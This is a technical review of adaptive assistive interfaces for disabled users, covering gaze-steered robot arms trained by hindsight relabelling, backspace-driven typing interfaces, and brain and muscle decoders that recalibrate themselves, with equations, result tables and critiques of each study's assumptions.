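$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{spec}}(\cdot \mid s_t, \tau)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{inpt}}(\cdot \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})\big) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f^{\text{inpt}}(\cdot \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

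over all the attempts it has stored, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of $f^{\text{inpt}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term makes the interface move the arm as the practised policy would have moved it for task $\tau$. The second is the bottleneck again, with a small weight ($\beta = 0.01$).

To use this loss, the system needs to know $\tau$, but it can't observe the user's task. It infers the task after the attempt, using hindsight relabelling. Suppose the arm sets off towards the fourth switch, the user exaggerates their gaze to the left, and the arm turns back and flips the second switch. The user presses "success", which reveals that the second switch was the target. The system takes that switch's position as $\tau$ and calculates which torques the practised policy would have applied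 in each state of the attempt. Those torques become the correct answers for the gaze recorded at each moment. An algorithm that simply imitated successful attempts would also have copied the detour towards the fourth switch.

Failed attempts are labelled the same way, on the assumption that a user who fails keeps trying for the same goal. If the user misses the second switch three times before hitting it, all four attempts are labelled "second switch". An attempt lasts up to 200 steps, so four button presses can produce up to 800 labelled examples.

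This procedure is closer to supervised learning than the method's name suggests. The button only indicates that the end of an attempt is a reliable record of what the user wanted; it does not score the torques. Chen and colleagues compare the procedure to DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches. Here the practised policy provides the labels instead of an expert.

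### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately by simulating a user whose command signal was the target's position with random noise added. They ran each version for 100 attempts with 10 random seeds.

| Version | Success, switches | Success, bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Full ASHA | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Always uses the encoder's average code, without sampling | 0.70 | 0.73 |
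| No bottleneck during practice | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| No relabelling of failures | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Imitates the codes that led to success, not the practised policy's torques | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Calibrated once, then fixed | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Random code, ignores the user | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Learns from scratch, no practice | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without relabelling failed attempts, ASHA scores only 0.02 to 0.04 above an interface that doesn't learn from the user. Almost all the benefit of adaptation in these simulations therefore depends on the assumption that users retry the same task until they succeed, which the simulated user always did.

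### The study with 12 people

Each participant made 50 attempts with ASHA and 50 with the video-calibrated interface, which was ASHA's starting point and stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues counted only the first attempt at each task, because tasks that are hard with a given interface are overrepresented among later attempts.

With the switches, the average success rate was 0.52 for ASHA and 0.41 for the fixed interface; with the bottles, the rates were 0.74 and 0.65. A repeated-measures analysis of variance found both differences significant ($F(1,11) = 8.26$ and $7.28$, $p < 0.05$). The two interfaces performed similarly at first, but ASHA did better after about 20 attempts, or four to five minutes of use.

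These gains are real but modest. After a million steps of practice and a calibration session, the arm still missed the correct switch on nearly half of first attempts. In the bottle task, which had only two bottles to choose from, an interface that picked skills at random succeeded 49% of the time. Chen and colleagues say participants felt more in control with ASHA. Average ratings were higher with ASHA (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7 for the bottles, 3.6 against 3.1 for the switches), but neither difference was statistically significant. One participant reported that, however they moved their eyes, the arm would go only to switches on the right in one phase and only to the second switch from the left in another.

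The feedback was also less noisy than it would be at home. The experimenters assigned each target, so the simulator could check attempts against it. The simulator ended an attempt as soon as the arm flipped the wrong switch and automatically recorded a failure when time ran out. Participants' button presses matched the simulator's classification of success or failure in 98% of attempts.

### Was the fourth switch a new task?

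Chen and colleagues also tested whether ASHA could learn tasks missing from its calibration. They calibrated it on the second and third switches from the left, then asked participants to use the second, third and fourth. The success rate rose substantially during the session and averaged 0.43 over 50 attempts.

The calibration data did not include the fourth switch, but the robot had practised flipping it. The paper's appendix lists five practice tasks, one for each of the five switches on the wall. So before any participant used the interface, the robot already had a code $z$ that made the arm flip the fourth switch. The interface still had to learn which gaze should produce that code.

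This ability is useful because a designer doesn't have to record a user's gaze for every task, but it doesn't show that ASHA can generalise to tasks outside the practice distribution. Testing that would have required leaving the fourth switch out of the first phase. In another experiment, three expert users turned a valve to any angle with 80% success, but the robot had already practised angles from the full circle. Formally, the method assumes that users' tasks come from the same distribution as the practice tasks. Chen and colleagues describe the practised skills as a "basis" from which users can build other behaviour by steering continuously. Some participants did guide the arm through intermediate positions, but on tasks the robot already knew.

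### When the user's tasks lie outside the distribution

Suppose a share $q$ of the things a person wants in a day lies outside the practice distribution. If the interface succeeds at a rate $p_{\text{in}}$ on practised tasks and $p_{\text{out}}$ on the rest, overall success is

$$(1-q)\,p_{\text{in}} + q\,p_{\text{out}}$$

The table takes $p_{\text{in}} = 0.74$ from the bottle study. The two values of $p_{\text{out}}$ are invented, because nobody has measured it. One assumes that the user always fails at unpractised tasks, and the other that the user can piece together a solution 30% of the time.

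| Share of tasks outside the distribution | Overall success if $p_{\text{out}} = 0$ | Overall success if $p_{\text{out}} = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 74% |
| 10% | 67% | 70% |
| 20% | 59% | 65% |
| 40% | 44% | 56% |

Impossible tasks lower the success rate, but they waste an even larger share of the user's time. In the bottle study, participants needed about 1.7 attempts per task. If a fifth of tasks are impossible and the user tries each of them five times, those tasks take up about two fifths of all attempts.

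More use doesn't fix this, because ASHA learns only from strings of attempts that end in success, and a task that never succeeds produces no label. Even a lucky success may not help. If the user manages to steer the arm to a doorbell, which the system never practised reaching, the system would take the doorbell's position as $\tau$ and use the practised policy to generate actions for getting there. Those actions may be poor because $\tau$ is unfamiliar, and the loss would then train the interface to copy them instead of the movements that worked.

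A designer can widen the distribution by adding new kinds of task, but each one needs another reward function and more simulation. Extra skills also make the user's gaze harder to interpret, because the interface has more possibilities to tell apart.

### When a user gives up on one task and succeeds at another

A user might try to flip switch A, fail three times, give up, and then flip switch B on the first try. ASHA's algorithm ends a sequence of attempts only when one succeeds, so it does not record that the user changed goals. It labels the three failed attempts as B, although the user was trying to signal A.

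To see how much harm this does, reduce the arm to a single joint, where a torque of $+1$ leads to A and $-1$ to B. The user has previously succeeded at A twice. In Chen and colleagues' implementation, the first term of the loss is a squared error between torques, and the output that minimises squared error is the average of the labels. Before the mishap, looking at A produced $+1$. Now two attempts' worth of examples call for $+1$ and three call for $-1$, so the best fit is

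$$\frac{2(+1) + 3(-1)}{5} = -0.2$$

When the user looks at A, the arm drifts towards B. (This leaves out the calibration data and the bottleneck, and assumes attempts of equal length.) ASHA never discards old data, so the bad labels stay. To get back to $+0.8$, the user would need 27 correctly labelled attempts at A to outweigh the three wrong ones, 25 more than they have. Meanwhile, A is harder to reach, so the user is more likely to give up on it again.

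In the study, Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by moving participants on to a new task after five failures and discarding those attempts. This happened on 20% of switch tasks and 6% of bottle tasks across all the interfaces they tested, so giving up would not be rare in daily life. At home there is no experimenter to announce that the task has changed, so the user would need a second button to abandon a task. Pressing it would discard the data on the tasks where the interface most needs to improve.

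### Letting the robot find its own skills

Chen and colleagues name the need for practice tasks and reward functions as a limitation, and suggest that a robot could discover a space of skills by itself. Research on unsupervised skill discovery does this by rewarding variety. A common objective, which Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, also use, is the mutual information between the skill code $Z$ and the states $S$ the robot visits:

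$$I(S;Z) = \mathcal{H}(S) - \mathcal{H}(S \mid Z)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures unpredictability. The robot scores well if it visits many different states overall, but its states are predictable once we know which skill it is using. With four skills that each flip a different switch, $\mathcal{H}(S)$ is 2 bits, $\mathcal{H}(S \mid Z)$ is 0, and the score is 2 bits. If all four flip the same switch, the score is 0. But four skills that leave the arm hanging in different corners of the room also score 2 bits, even though no user needs them.

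Mehta, Parekh and Losey (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations*, applied the idea of rewarding variety to an assistive arm, and narrowed it by assuming that people use robots to change things around them. Their robot earns reward for bringing objects into unfamiliar states and for keeping its hand near an object:

$$r(s) \approx \log \|s_O - s_O^k\| - \min_{o} d(s_R, o)$$

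Here $s_O$ is the current state of all the objects, $s_O^k$ is the $k$-th most similar state in the robot's recent memory, and $d(s_R, o)$ is the distance from the hand to object $o$. A robot that closed the drawer last time can gain more reward by opening it this time. Mehta and colleagues then record the resulting behaviour and compress it, so that each direction of a joystick triggers a coordinated movement such as pulling the drawer. They wanted disabled users not to have to depend on a caregiver to demonstrate tasks.

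With a best-case operator, these controls outperformed controls learned from seven people's demonstrations, especially when the demonstrations were noisy. In the user study, people without disabilities finished tasks faster and changed direction less often than with a standard interface, but the robot had also learned movements that they didn't expect and found confusing.

Mehta and colleagues do not need a list of tasks, but they acknowledge two other requirements in its place. The designer must be able to simulate some of the environments the user will encounter, and the robot must be able to measure where every object is. The reward also reflects an assumption about what users want, since it does not encourage the robot to learn to hold a phone still or scratch the user's arm.

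ASHA couldn't use skills like these without changes. Its relabelling starts from a finished task and works out how to perform it properly, which requires a mapping from outcomes to codes. In phase one, the specification encoder learns that mapping from the designer's tasks. Methods that maximise $I(S;Z)$ usually train a network to match states with skills, and this network could perhaps provide the mapping instead, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

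Unguided discovery often produces irrelevant or unsafe behaviour, so newer work involves people again. Hussonnois and colleagues have a person watch short clips of the robot and name what it is doing, or mark the clip as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and the robot gets extra reward for behaviour that is likely to earn a relevant one. They also prove that naming scales better than comparing pairs of clips. As the number of categories grows, a comparison becomes less likely to provide information about a relevant one, while a label stays equally informative. But the number of relevant categories is fixed in advance, so the tasks are still partly specified beforehand. They tested the method on 2D navigation and simulated walking robots, with a program giving the labels. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) instead uses scores from a large pre-trained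 model to raise or lower the reward for each discovered behaviour.

### Letting a model list the goals in the room

Designers can avoid having to foresee the user's tasks by using a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture. Given an image of the room, the model can list what a person might want to do there.

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind for a wheeled robot with two arms. While the user drives the robot by hand, one model lists plausible combinations of a skill and an object, such as "pour" and "pot". A second model picks one based on how the robot has been moving. The system runs this step several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. The user accepts or rejects the suggestion with a key press, and the robot carries out accepted suggestions using a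 library of ready-made skills. When someone moves a jar of pasta past a laptop towards a cooking pot, a model with some common sense picks the pot, while a method based on distance may pick the laptop.

In a study with 13 able-bodied people, CASPER completed 88.9% of tasks, compared with 76.4% for fully manual control. Two older inference methods, one based on distance and one on Bayes' rule, completed 40.3% and 45.0%. These methods could only infer which object to grasp, so Liu and colleagues gave them an advantage by having CASPER choose the skill.

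CASPER has to commit to one goal from a list. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* keeps several goals in play and asks a language model for new ones as the scene changes. To decide how many proposals are enough, it uses the Good–Turing estimate of coverage,

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of proposals so far and $f_1$ is the number of goals that have come up exactly once. The system stops at 0.95, for instance when 3 goals out of 60 proposals are one-offs, and in practice it drops those one-offs. The remaining goals start with a probability proportional to how often the model proposed them, and the user's joystick movements then shift these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

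High coverage means that the language model has run out of new suggestions, but the list may still omit what a particular user wants. If the user wants to prop up the laptop with the pasta jar, the model may suggest it once or never, and a goal with zero probability stays at zero however the user moves the joystick. As a safeguard, the system hands back full control when the user's movements match none of the goals. It also keeps the robot's share of the blended command at 10% even when it is confident.

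In a study with 12 people, the system reached 100% success on unfamiliar tasks by the third run, compared with about 67% for *SAPS*, which had the advantage of receiving the user's spoken goal. But participants repeated those tasks only with the new system, so some of the improvement may come from their own practice. Its success rate and completion times were similar to those of plain joystick control, but participants spent less time using the joystick, and 11 of the 12 preferred the new system to the alternatives. Some complained that CASPER kept interrupting them with the wrong goal, which fits poorly with the results of Liu and colleagues, though the two studies ran CASPER on different language models.

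Both systems assume the user can already steer the robot with a joystick-like device. They have learned a lot about rooms but nothing about how an individual user signals, so they couldn't distinguish a user who looks at the switch they want from one who looks away from it.

Tay, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Intent at a Glance*, tried the approach with gaze alone. Their system, GAMMA, uses smart glasses to detect when a person's eyes rest on a spot for two seconds, marks these spots in order on a picture of the scene, and gives the picture to a vision-language model to infer what the person wants. The best model was right in 94% of 30 laboratory scenes and 73% of 45 more natural ones, where it picked from ten written instructions. With GAMMA, six students finished tasks in less than half the time they needed with a panel of on-screen buttons selected by eye. Four of the six still preferred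 the panel, mainly because it gave them more direct control and let them recover from mistakes.

GAMMA needs no training on the individual user because it assumes that everyone looks at the objects they want. This held for five of the six participants, but the sixth also kept glancing at the robot. It would have held for fewer of ASHA's participants, one of whom looked at the switch next to the correct one to pull the arm further over. ASHA's participants may have picked up such habits by compensating for an unreliable interface, but someone who has used such an interface for years could have them too.

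Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CASPER can only represent a goal as a skill plus an object, which leaves out how the user wants something done, such as the path the arm should take. Tay and colleagues also assume a fixed set of robot skills. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* relaxes this assumption by having a language model write new skills as code and revise them after the user's corrections. However, the user has to perform an unfamiliar task by hand the first time, which is hardest for people with the least movement.

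The latest designs give the goal to a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *I See What You Want* (2026), a second model infers the user's mission from how they operate the robot and writes it as the instruction. The robot follows that instruction until the next handover, so a wrong inference affects everything it does in between. In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), users say what they want. The robot does the long reaching movements and prompts the user to steer when it has to make contact with an object. The system doesn't have to infer the goal, but its users must be able to speak and to steer the robot through the most delicate part of the task.

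## Prior interfaces: improving a mapping that already works

Assistron's users must already have working controls. In *X2T*, Gao and colleagues likewise assume that the user already has some way of typing, which they call the default interface, and they use the user's corrections to improve it.

### One selection at a time

In the main experiment, a screen shows eight words in a circle. The user looks at a word, a webcam photographs their eyes, and the interface types one of the eight. If it types the wrong word, the user deletes it with a backspace. The interface records a reward of 0 for a word the user deletes and 1 for a word that stays. Users have to delete wrong words anyway, so this feedback takes no extra effort.

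This feedback is also much easier to learn from than the feedback in the robot arm study, where one button press covered about 13 seconds of movement. Here the user judges every selection separately. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem. In each round, the program receives a context (the command signal $x$), takes one action $a$, and gets a reward for it. The action doesn't affect which context comes next, so the program doesn't need to consider later consequences. The action value $Q(x,a)$ is then the probability that the user accepts $a$, and the best policy is the one with the fewest backspaces.

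Unlike in supervised learning, the program gets feedback only on the action it took. If the user keeps a word, that shows which word they were looking at, but if they delete it, any of the other seven could have been right.

Real typing doesn't quite fit this description, because each word depends on the previous ones and people change how they look at the screen as they get used to the interface. Gao and colleagues found that X2T still worked well.

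### Multiplying by the default

When the default interface receives the command signal $x$, it gives action $a$ probability $\bar\pi(a \mid x)$. X2T needs access to these probabilities but not to the way the default calculates them. It also trains a neural network on past selections to predict $p_\theta(r=1 \mid x,a)$, the probability that the user will accept $a$.

To combine the two, imagine that the default picks an action and the user accepts it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the action was $a$:

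$$p(a \mid x, r=1) = \frac{p(r=1 \mid x,a)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(r=1 \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting in the network's prediction and the default's probability gives X2T's rule:

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p_\theta(r=1 \mid x,a)\;\bar\pi(a \mid x)$$

Here is an example with three words and invented numbers:

| Word | Default probability | Predicted acceptance | Product | X2T probability |
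|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The products add up to 0.44, which is how often the user would accept the default's choices if it picked them at random according to its own probabilities. Picking at random with X2T's probabilities raises this to 0.66, and always picking the second word raises it to 0.9. In the gaze study, Gao and colleagues had X2T always take the most probable action, because random picks didn't help it explore and sometimes made it less accurate.

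The rule doesn't always choose the word with the highest predicted acceptance. If the first word's acceptance were 0.5 instead of 0.2, its product would be 0.30, and the rule would choose it over the second word, even though the user is far more likely to accept the second. Trusting the default makes sense while the network has little data. Later it can cause avoidable mistakes, because the rule doesn't reduce the default's weight as data accumulate. The default matters less only if the network's predictions become more extreme.

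If the default gives the right word a probability of zero, the product is zero whatever the network predicts, so X2T will never type that word, even if the user keeps rejecting all the others. A very small probability is nearly as bad. If the default gives the right word 0.001 and a wrong one 0.9, X2T will choose the right word only if the network predicts that the user is over 900 times as likely to accept it as the wrong one. Giving every action a reasonable minimum probability would avoid both problems.

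### The gaze study

Twelve people, with an average age of 21, copied sentences by looking at one word at a time. The default interface used iTracker, an existing gaze-tracking network, and picked the button closest to the estimated gaze. The researchers calibrated it by having each participant look at every button in turn. Each participant then made 250 selections with the default, which supplied X2T's starting data, and 250 more with each interface. Half used X2T first in this second stage. Each selection took about 4 seconds, or roughly 17 minutes for 250.

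X2T's network estimated a point on the screen from the eye images, and its predicted acceptance for a button depended on how close the button was to that point. The network learned to estimate the point from which selections the user kept, without being given the user's actual gaze position.

The two interfaces were equally accurate at first. X2T kept its initial accuracy while the default interface became less accurate, possibly because participants moved their heads and the light changed. Ten of the 12 participants did better with X2T, and the overall difference in accuracy was statistically significant ($F(1,11) = 17.23$, $p < 0.01$). The main benefit of X2T in this study was to prevent a decline. It helped less when a participant's default interface already worked well.

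The task was easier than writing one's own message, because the researchers always put the next word of the sentence on one of the eight buttons.

### Did the users adapt too?

Gao and colleagues also tested whether people changed how they used their eyes in response to X2T. They trained X2T on images that participants had produced while using the default interface, with a program supplying the backspaces. X2T was less accurate than when it learned from images produced while people were using X2T itself. This suggests that the participants had adapted to X2T, so the data it learns from depend partly on X2T itself.

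Gao and colleagues ran the default interface on the images from the X2T sessions, to rule out the possibility that people had simply given clearer signals in those sessions. The default did worse than X2T, and they concluded that users had adapted to X2T specifically. That doesn't quite follow, since a better interface would win this comparison even if nobody had adapted. It would be stronger evidence of adaptation if switching from default-session images to X2T-session images helped X2T more than it helped the default.

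### What the prior contributed

For a larger test, the researchers replayed letters that 60 people had drawn on a tablet, with random noise added to the pen strokes. The interface had to choose among 26 letters and a space. X2T was again significantly more accurate than the default ($F(1,59) = 37.46$, $p < 0.0001$).

X2T's interface also became highly specific to its user. For four randomly chosen people, an interface trained on their own drawings was right 99.5%, 46.3%, 97.5% and 99.3% of the time. On anyone else's drawings, none of the four was right more than 6.1% of the time, compared with about 3.7% for random guessing. But the database has only two drawings of each lower-case letter per person, so X2T kept receiving noisy copies of the same few dozen drawings. It would probably do worse on new handwriting from the same person.

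Gao and colleagues then removed parts of X2T one at a time. Without training on recordings from the default interface, X2T performed worse at first but soon caught up. When it couldn't learn during use, it started well but fell behind. It performed worse throughout when they replaced the default interface's probabilities with equal ones.

One reason is that a good default produces better data. A correct guess gives a correctly labelled example, while a wrong guess rules out only one character. An interface that guesses at random among 27 characters is right about once in 27 attempts, so it collects far fewer labelled examples than a default that is right 60% of the time.

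Another possible reason is specific to this experiment. The default's probabilities included those of a language model, which predicted the next letter from the text so far, while X2T's network took only the drawing as input. Removing the default therefore also removed all information about spelling, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that from the effect of losing the default's predictions from the drawings.

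### One person with a brain implant

In a pilot study, one participant typed using a 128-channel implant that records from the surface of the brain. X2T chose the right button in 60.7% of 300 selections. The default interface, run on the same brain signals, chose correctly in 46.3%. With four buttons, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The default never picked the top button, while X2T picked it in 70.2% of the cases where the participant wanted it. For this study, Gao and colleagues gave all four buttons equal prior probability, so multiplying by the prior couldn't make X2T less likely to pick the top button. X2T still depended on the default, because its network started from the default's weights.

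The comparison favoured X2T because its training data were more recent and included two sessions recorded after the default's data ended. The researchers also had a program supply the backspaces to save session time. The pilot therefore shows that correct yes-or-no feedback can update an outdated brain decoder, but it does not show that this participant could have provided that feedback.

### What a backspace can mean

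X2T assumes that users have a separate way to backspace. It also assumes that they usually delete wrong selections and keep right ones. In the gaze study, users did this for 98.6% of selections, but they were copying sentences the researchers had chosen, so they had no reason to change their minds.

To see what happens when people are less consistent, suppose an action is right with probability $q$. The user deletes right selections with probability $d$ and lets wrong ones stand with probability $k$. The share of selections that survive, which is what X2T's network learns to predict, is

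$$q(1-d) + (1-q)k = k + (1-d-k)\,q$$

If $d$ and $k$ are the same for all actions and add up to less than 1, better actions still survive more often. When both are 0.5, survival no longer depends on $q$. This fits a test in which Gao and colleagues flipped the rewards at random. X2T beat the default over a wide range of error rates and did worse only when half the rewards were wrong.

Inconsistent feedback also makes the predicted acceptances more alike, which gives the default more influence. In the three-word example, flipping a quarter of the rewards is enough to bring the first word level with the second.

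Real users' errors are unlikely to be this even. Suppose a user's fixed word board has "tired" next to "sleepy", and on a given glance they want "tired" with 70% probability and "sleepy" with 30%. They always delete "tired" if they wanted "sleepy", but if they wanted "tired" and get "sleepy", they keep it 60% of the time because it is close enough and correcting it takes effort. "Tired" therefore survives 70% of the time, and "sleepy" survives 72% of the time, 30% because it is right and 42% because the user tolerates it.

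So if the default interface doesn't favor any word, X2T types "sleepy". Backspaces fall from 30% to 28% of selections, but the share of selections that leave an unintended word in the text rises from 0% to 42%.

The opposite error occurs when users change their minds. Suppose someone picks "angry", sees it on the screen and decides that "annoyed" would be more tactful. The interface typed the word they had picked but records a mistake. If this person often has second thoughts about blunt words, X2T will become less likely to type those words, even when the person looks straight at them.

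A backspace also can't mark an answer as partly right. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), a man with a speech implant rated whole sentences, with options that included "mostly correct" and "incorrect". Two wrong words matter more in a three-word sentence than in a ten-word one, so the researchers had to ask him where he set the cutoff, and he said he used a percentage.

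For people who can't press a separate key, Gao and colleagues suggest a sip-and-puff device, a tube that the user sucks or blows on, or a classifier that detects disapproval in facial expressions or brain activity. *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier test of a version of the brain-activity approach with eight people. It used error-related potentials, which are measurable brain responses to seeing something go wrong. As a device moved around a grid towards a target that only the user knew, the system learned which responses meant "error" while also working out the target. Users had usable control from the start, without calibration. This was possible because the task was so constrained that the method could rely on assumptions about what the user might want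 instead of a backspace key.

### Decoders trained on thousands of people

X2T does not specify where the default interface comes from. For muscle signals, it can now be trained on data from many other people. Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, describe a wristband from Meta that records the electrical activity of muscles through the skin. They trained its decoders by supervised learning, using recordings of people who wore the band while following on-screen instructions to make particular movements. The instructions served as labels, except in the wrist task, where the labels were wrist angles measured by cameras.

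The first test was whether one person's gesture decoder would work for another. Separate decoders were trained for 100 people, and for 98 of them, their own decoder worked better than any of the other 99. People also didn't fall into obvious groups, so a designer couldn't cover everyone by building decoders for a few typical users.

Pooling the data worked much better. New users who had no meaningful experience with such a decoder achieved the following median results:

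| Task | People in training data | New users | With the wristband | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor with the wrist | 162 | 17 | 1.51 seconds per target | 0.68 seconds with a laptop trackpad |
| Pinches, taps and swipes | 4,900 | 24 | 0.88 gestures per second | 1.45 with a game controller |
| Handwriting without a pen | 6,627 | 20 | 20.9 words per minute | 25.1 when writing with no decoder |

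All of them completed every trial. They also adapted to the decoder, and supervisors helped by telling them, for instance, to swipe faster.

A decoder like this is a far better prior interface than X2T's defaults, but data from the individual user still improved it. Fine-tuning on 20 minutes of the new user's labelled handwriting improved the median character error rate by 16%. People for whom the general decoder worked worst tended to gain the most. Fine-tuning the largest decoder on a different person's data usually made it worse.

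The user's own data also improve a decoder much more than the same amount of data from other people, at least when the decoder was trained on few people. For a decoder trained on 25 people, 20 minutes of data from the new user improved accuracy as much as another 14,000 minutes from others. This advantage shrinks as the training group grows.

The approach assumes that the new user's muscles work roughly like those of the people in the training data, and that a company can bring thousands of people into a laboratory. It also fixes the set of gestures in advance.

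### Recalibrating from inferred targets

Brain implants have the further problem that a good decoder gets worse over time, because electrodes shift, devices degrade and neurons change how they respond. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, measured this in five years of recordings from a paralysed man known as T5. After one or two weeks, a decoder typically added a constant push in a wrong direction, 79% as strong as his own full effort to move the cursor. Correcting for this push is fairly easy, but correcting for neurons that start to respond to different directions of movement is harder.

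The first implants of this kind needed a retraining session before every use, according to the review *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration*. To avoid these sessions, researchers developed retrospective target inference. When the user clicks on something, the system assumes they were trying to reach it and labels the preceding brain activity accordingly. ASHA similarly relabels an attempt after a success.

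Wilson and colleagues' version, PRI-T, also works when the user isn't clicking. It divides the screen into a grid, for instance 20 by 20, and treats the cell the user wants at time $t$ as a hidden target $g_t$. From the cursor's positions and velocities, $o_t$, it calculates

$$p(g_{1:N} \mid o_{1:N}) \propto p(g_1) \prod_{t=2}^{N} p(g_t \mid g_{t-1}) \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(o_t \mid g_t)$$

The middle factors describe how targets change over time, and the last factors describe how the cursor moves when the user wants a given target. The system retrains the decoder to point towards the inferred targets and can give more weight to those inferred with more confidence. Like older shared-autonomy methods, this approach needs a list of goals and a user model, but they are less restrictive here because the list covers the whole screen and the user model assumes little beyond people pushing the cursor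 towards what they want.

T5 used PRI-T in sessions spread over 28 days with no supervised retraining. PRI-T consistently outperformed both a decoder that corrected only for the constant push and a method that realigns new brain activity with old patterns. The evidence for everyday use is more indirect, because it comes from recordings of a second man, T11, writing emails, browsing and reading, on which Wilson and colleagues later trained decoders using PRI-T. With more data, these decoders came closer to the performance of supervised ones but didn't match it.

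PRI-T works only if the drift between updates is small. In a 60-day simulation, reaching a target took 1.50 seconds with daily updates, about the same as with supervised retraining, but 7.91 seconds with a single update on day 60. The user has to be able to reach the target eventually, however clumsily, because the way they correct the decoder's errors shows where they want to go. If they can't control the cursor, they can't provide this information.

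### Recalibrating from a language model's corrections

For text, a language model can supply the labels for retraining. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), participant T5 imagined holding a pen and tried to write sentences shown on a screen. A neural network turned his brain activity into letter probabilities, and language models turned these into the most plausible sentence. The system then treated that sentence as correct and retrained the network on it, mixing in older data so the network wouldn't forget what it had learned.

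Over 403 days and 15 evaluation sessions, accuracy averaged 93.84%, at about 73 characters per minute. A copy of the network without the updates became less accurate after the first month. T5 copied sentences from a standard collection of English texts and told the researchers when he finished each one so they could start the update.

This method, CORP, assumes that the output is mostly right to begin with, that updates are frequent, and that the user wants to write something to which the language model gives a reasonably high probability. Fan and colleagues' first language model has a vocabulary of 130,000 words. A nickname outside that vocabulary can't be output, just like a word to which X2T's default gives a probability of zero. The system replaces the nickname with a word from the vocabulary, then trains the network to read the same brain activity as the replacement. X2T's user could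 reject a mistake with a backspace, but CORP as tested doesn't use backspaces.

*Pre-training, personalization, and self-calibration* applies a similar idea to muscle signals. Its decoder sorts new recordings into clusters, treats the clusters as gesture labels and retrains itself on them. The method assumes that the signals change slowly.

Implants are now used in daily life. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Casey, the man who rated his own sentences, and Nick, one of the researchers, describe nearly two years of almost daily use at Casey's home. Casey controls speech and a cursor without a researcher in the room or a lengthy recalibration each day. His speech decoder worked in the first research session, but the cursor control he needed to work independently came later.

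### Who has no usable prior?

Population-trained decoders are least certain to work for the people who most need assistive interfaces. Kaifosh and Reardon trained their decoders on able-bodied people and say it is unclear whether the decoders will work for clinical populations, although they find early results promising. Someone with a spinal cord injury may have only faint activity in a few muscles, in a pattern that no training participant produced.

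Such a person may still be able to get their own decoder. In *MyoGestic*, researchers found several usable muscle signals in each of seven people, four with spinal cord injuries and three with amputations, in under ten minutes per person. The person doesn't need to resemble anyone else, but they must have some muscle activity they can control and someone to set up the equipment.

Self-recalibration does not help people whose decoder has never worked, and it may not help those whose decoder has stopped working. If a person spends several weeks in hospital without using the implant, the signals may drift too far for either PRI-T or CORP to recalibrate the decoder, and the person would need another supervised session.

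People also need different things from an interface even when the decoding works. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (2026) reports that researchers spent 22 months designing and revising the screen controls for one implant user as his needs changed.

The gap is wider for robots than for typing. A language model can rule out most letter sequences, but an interface has no comparable way to work out which of many possible arm movements an unfamiliar user's glance refers to. For some users, even Chen and colleagues' video-calibrated interface might be worse than a random start. But with a random start, nearly every early attempt fails, and the interface learns very little from a success button about what to do instead.

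## Recorded data in place of stated assumptions

An interface can avoid starting with random behavior if there are recordings of a person using another interface that succeeds fairly often. Gao and colleagues (2023) built ORBIT (Offline RL-Bootstrapped InTerface) on such recordings. ORBIT first learns from the recordings alone (offline pre-training), then keeps learning while the current user operates it (online fine-tuning). It does not need a list of tasks, a reward function for each task, or information about how the older interface works inside.

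### What the recordings contain

In the main test, a simulated navigation task, the user steers a dot with their eyes through rooms joined by narrow gaps, towards a target in one of four corners. Each step of a recorded attempt has the dot's position $s_t$, the command signal $x_t$ (128 numbers from a webcam picture, as in ASHA) and the velocity $a_t$ that the default interface chose. The recording ends with a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, and it doesn't include the target.

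The default interface moved the dot left, right, up or down when the user looked at the corresponding part of the screen. Getting through a gap this way required precise gaze, so users often got stuck in corners of the wrong room. The recordings therefore include failures as well as successes that took long detours.

### Inferring the target from the reward

ORBIT first has to work out what the user wanted in each attempt. A network called the trajectory encoder, $e_\phi$, reads the positions, commands and rewards up to step $t$ and compresses them into a code $z_t$, which has just two numbers in the navigation task. A second network, the reward decoder $d_\psi$, takes the code and some position from the same attempt and predicts whether the user got a success for arriving there. Both networks train to minimise

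$$\ell_{\text{RPE}} = \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t,t'} H\big(d_\psi(e_\phi(\tau_{0:t}),\, s_{t'+1}),\ r_{t'}\big)$$

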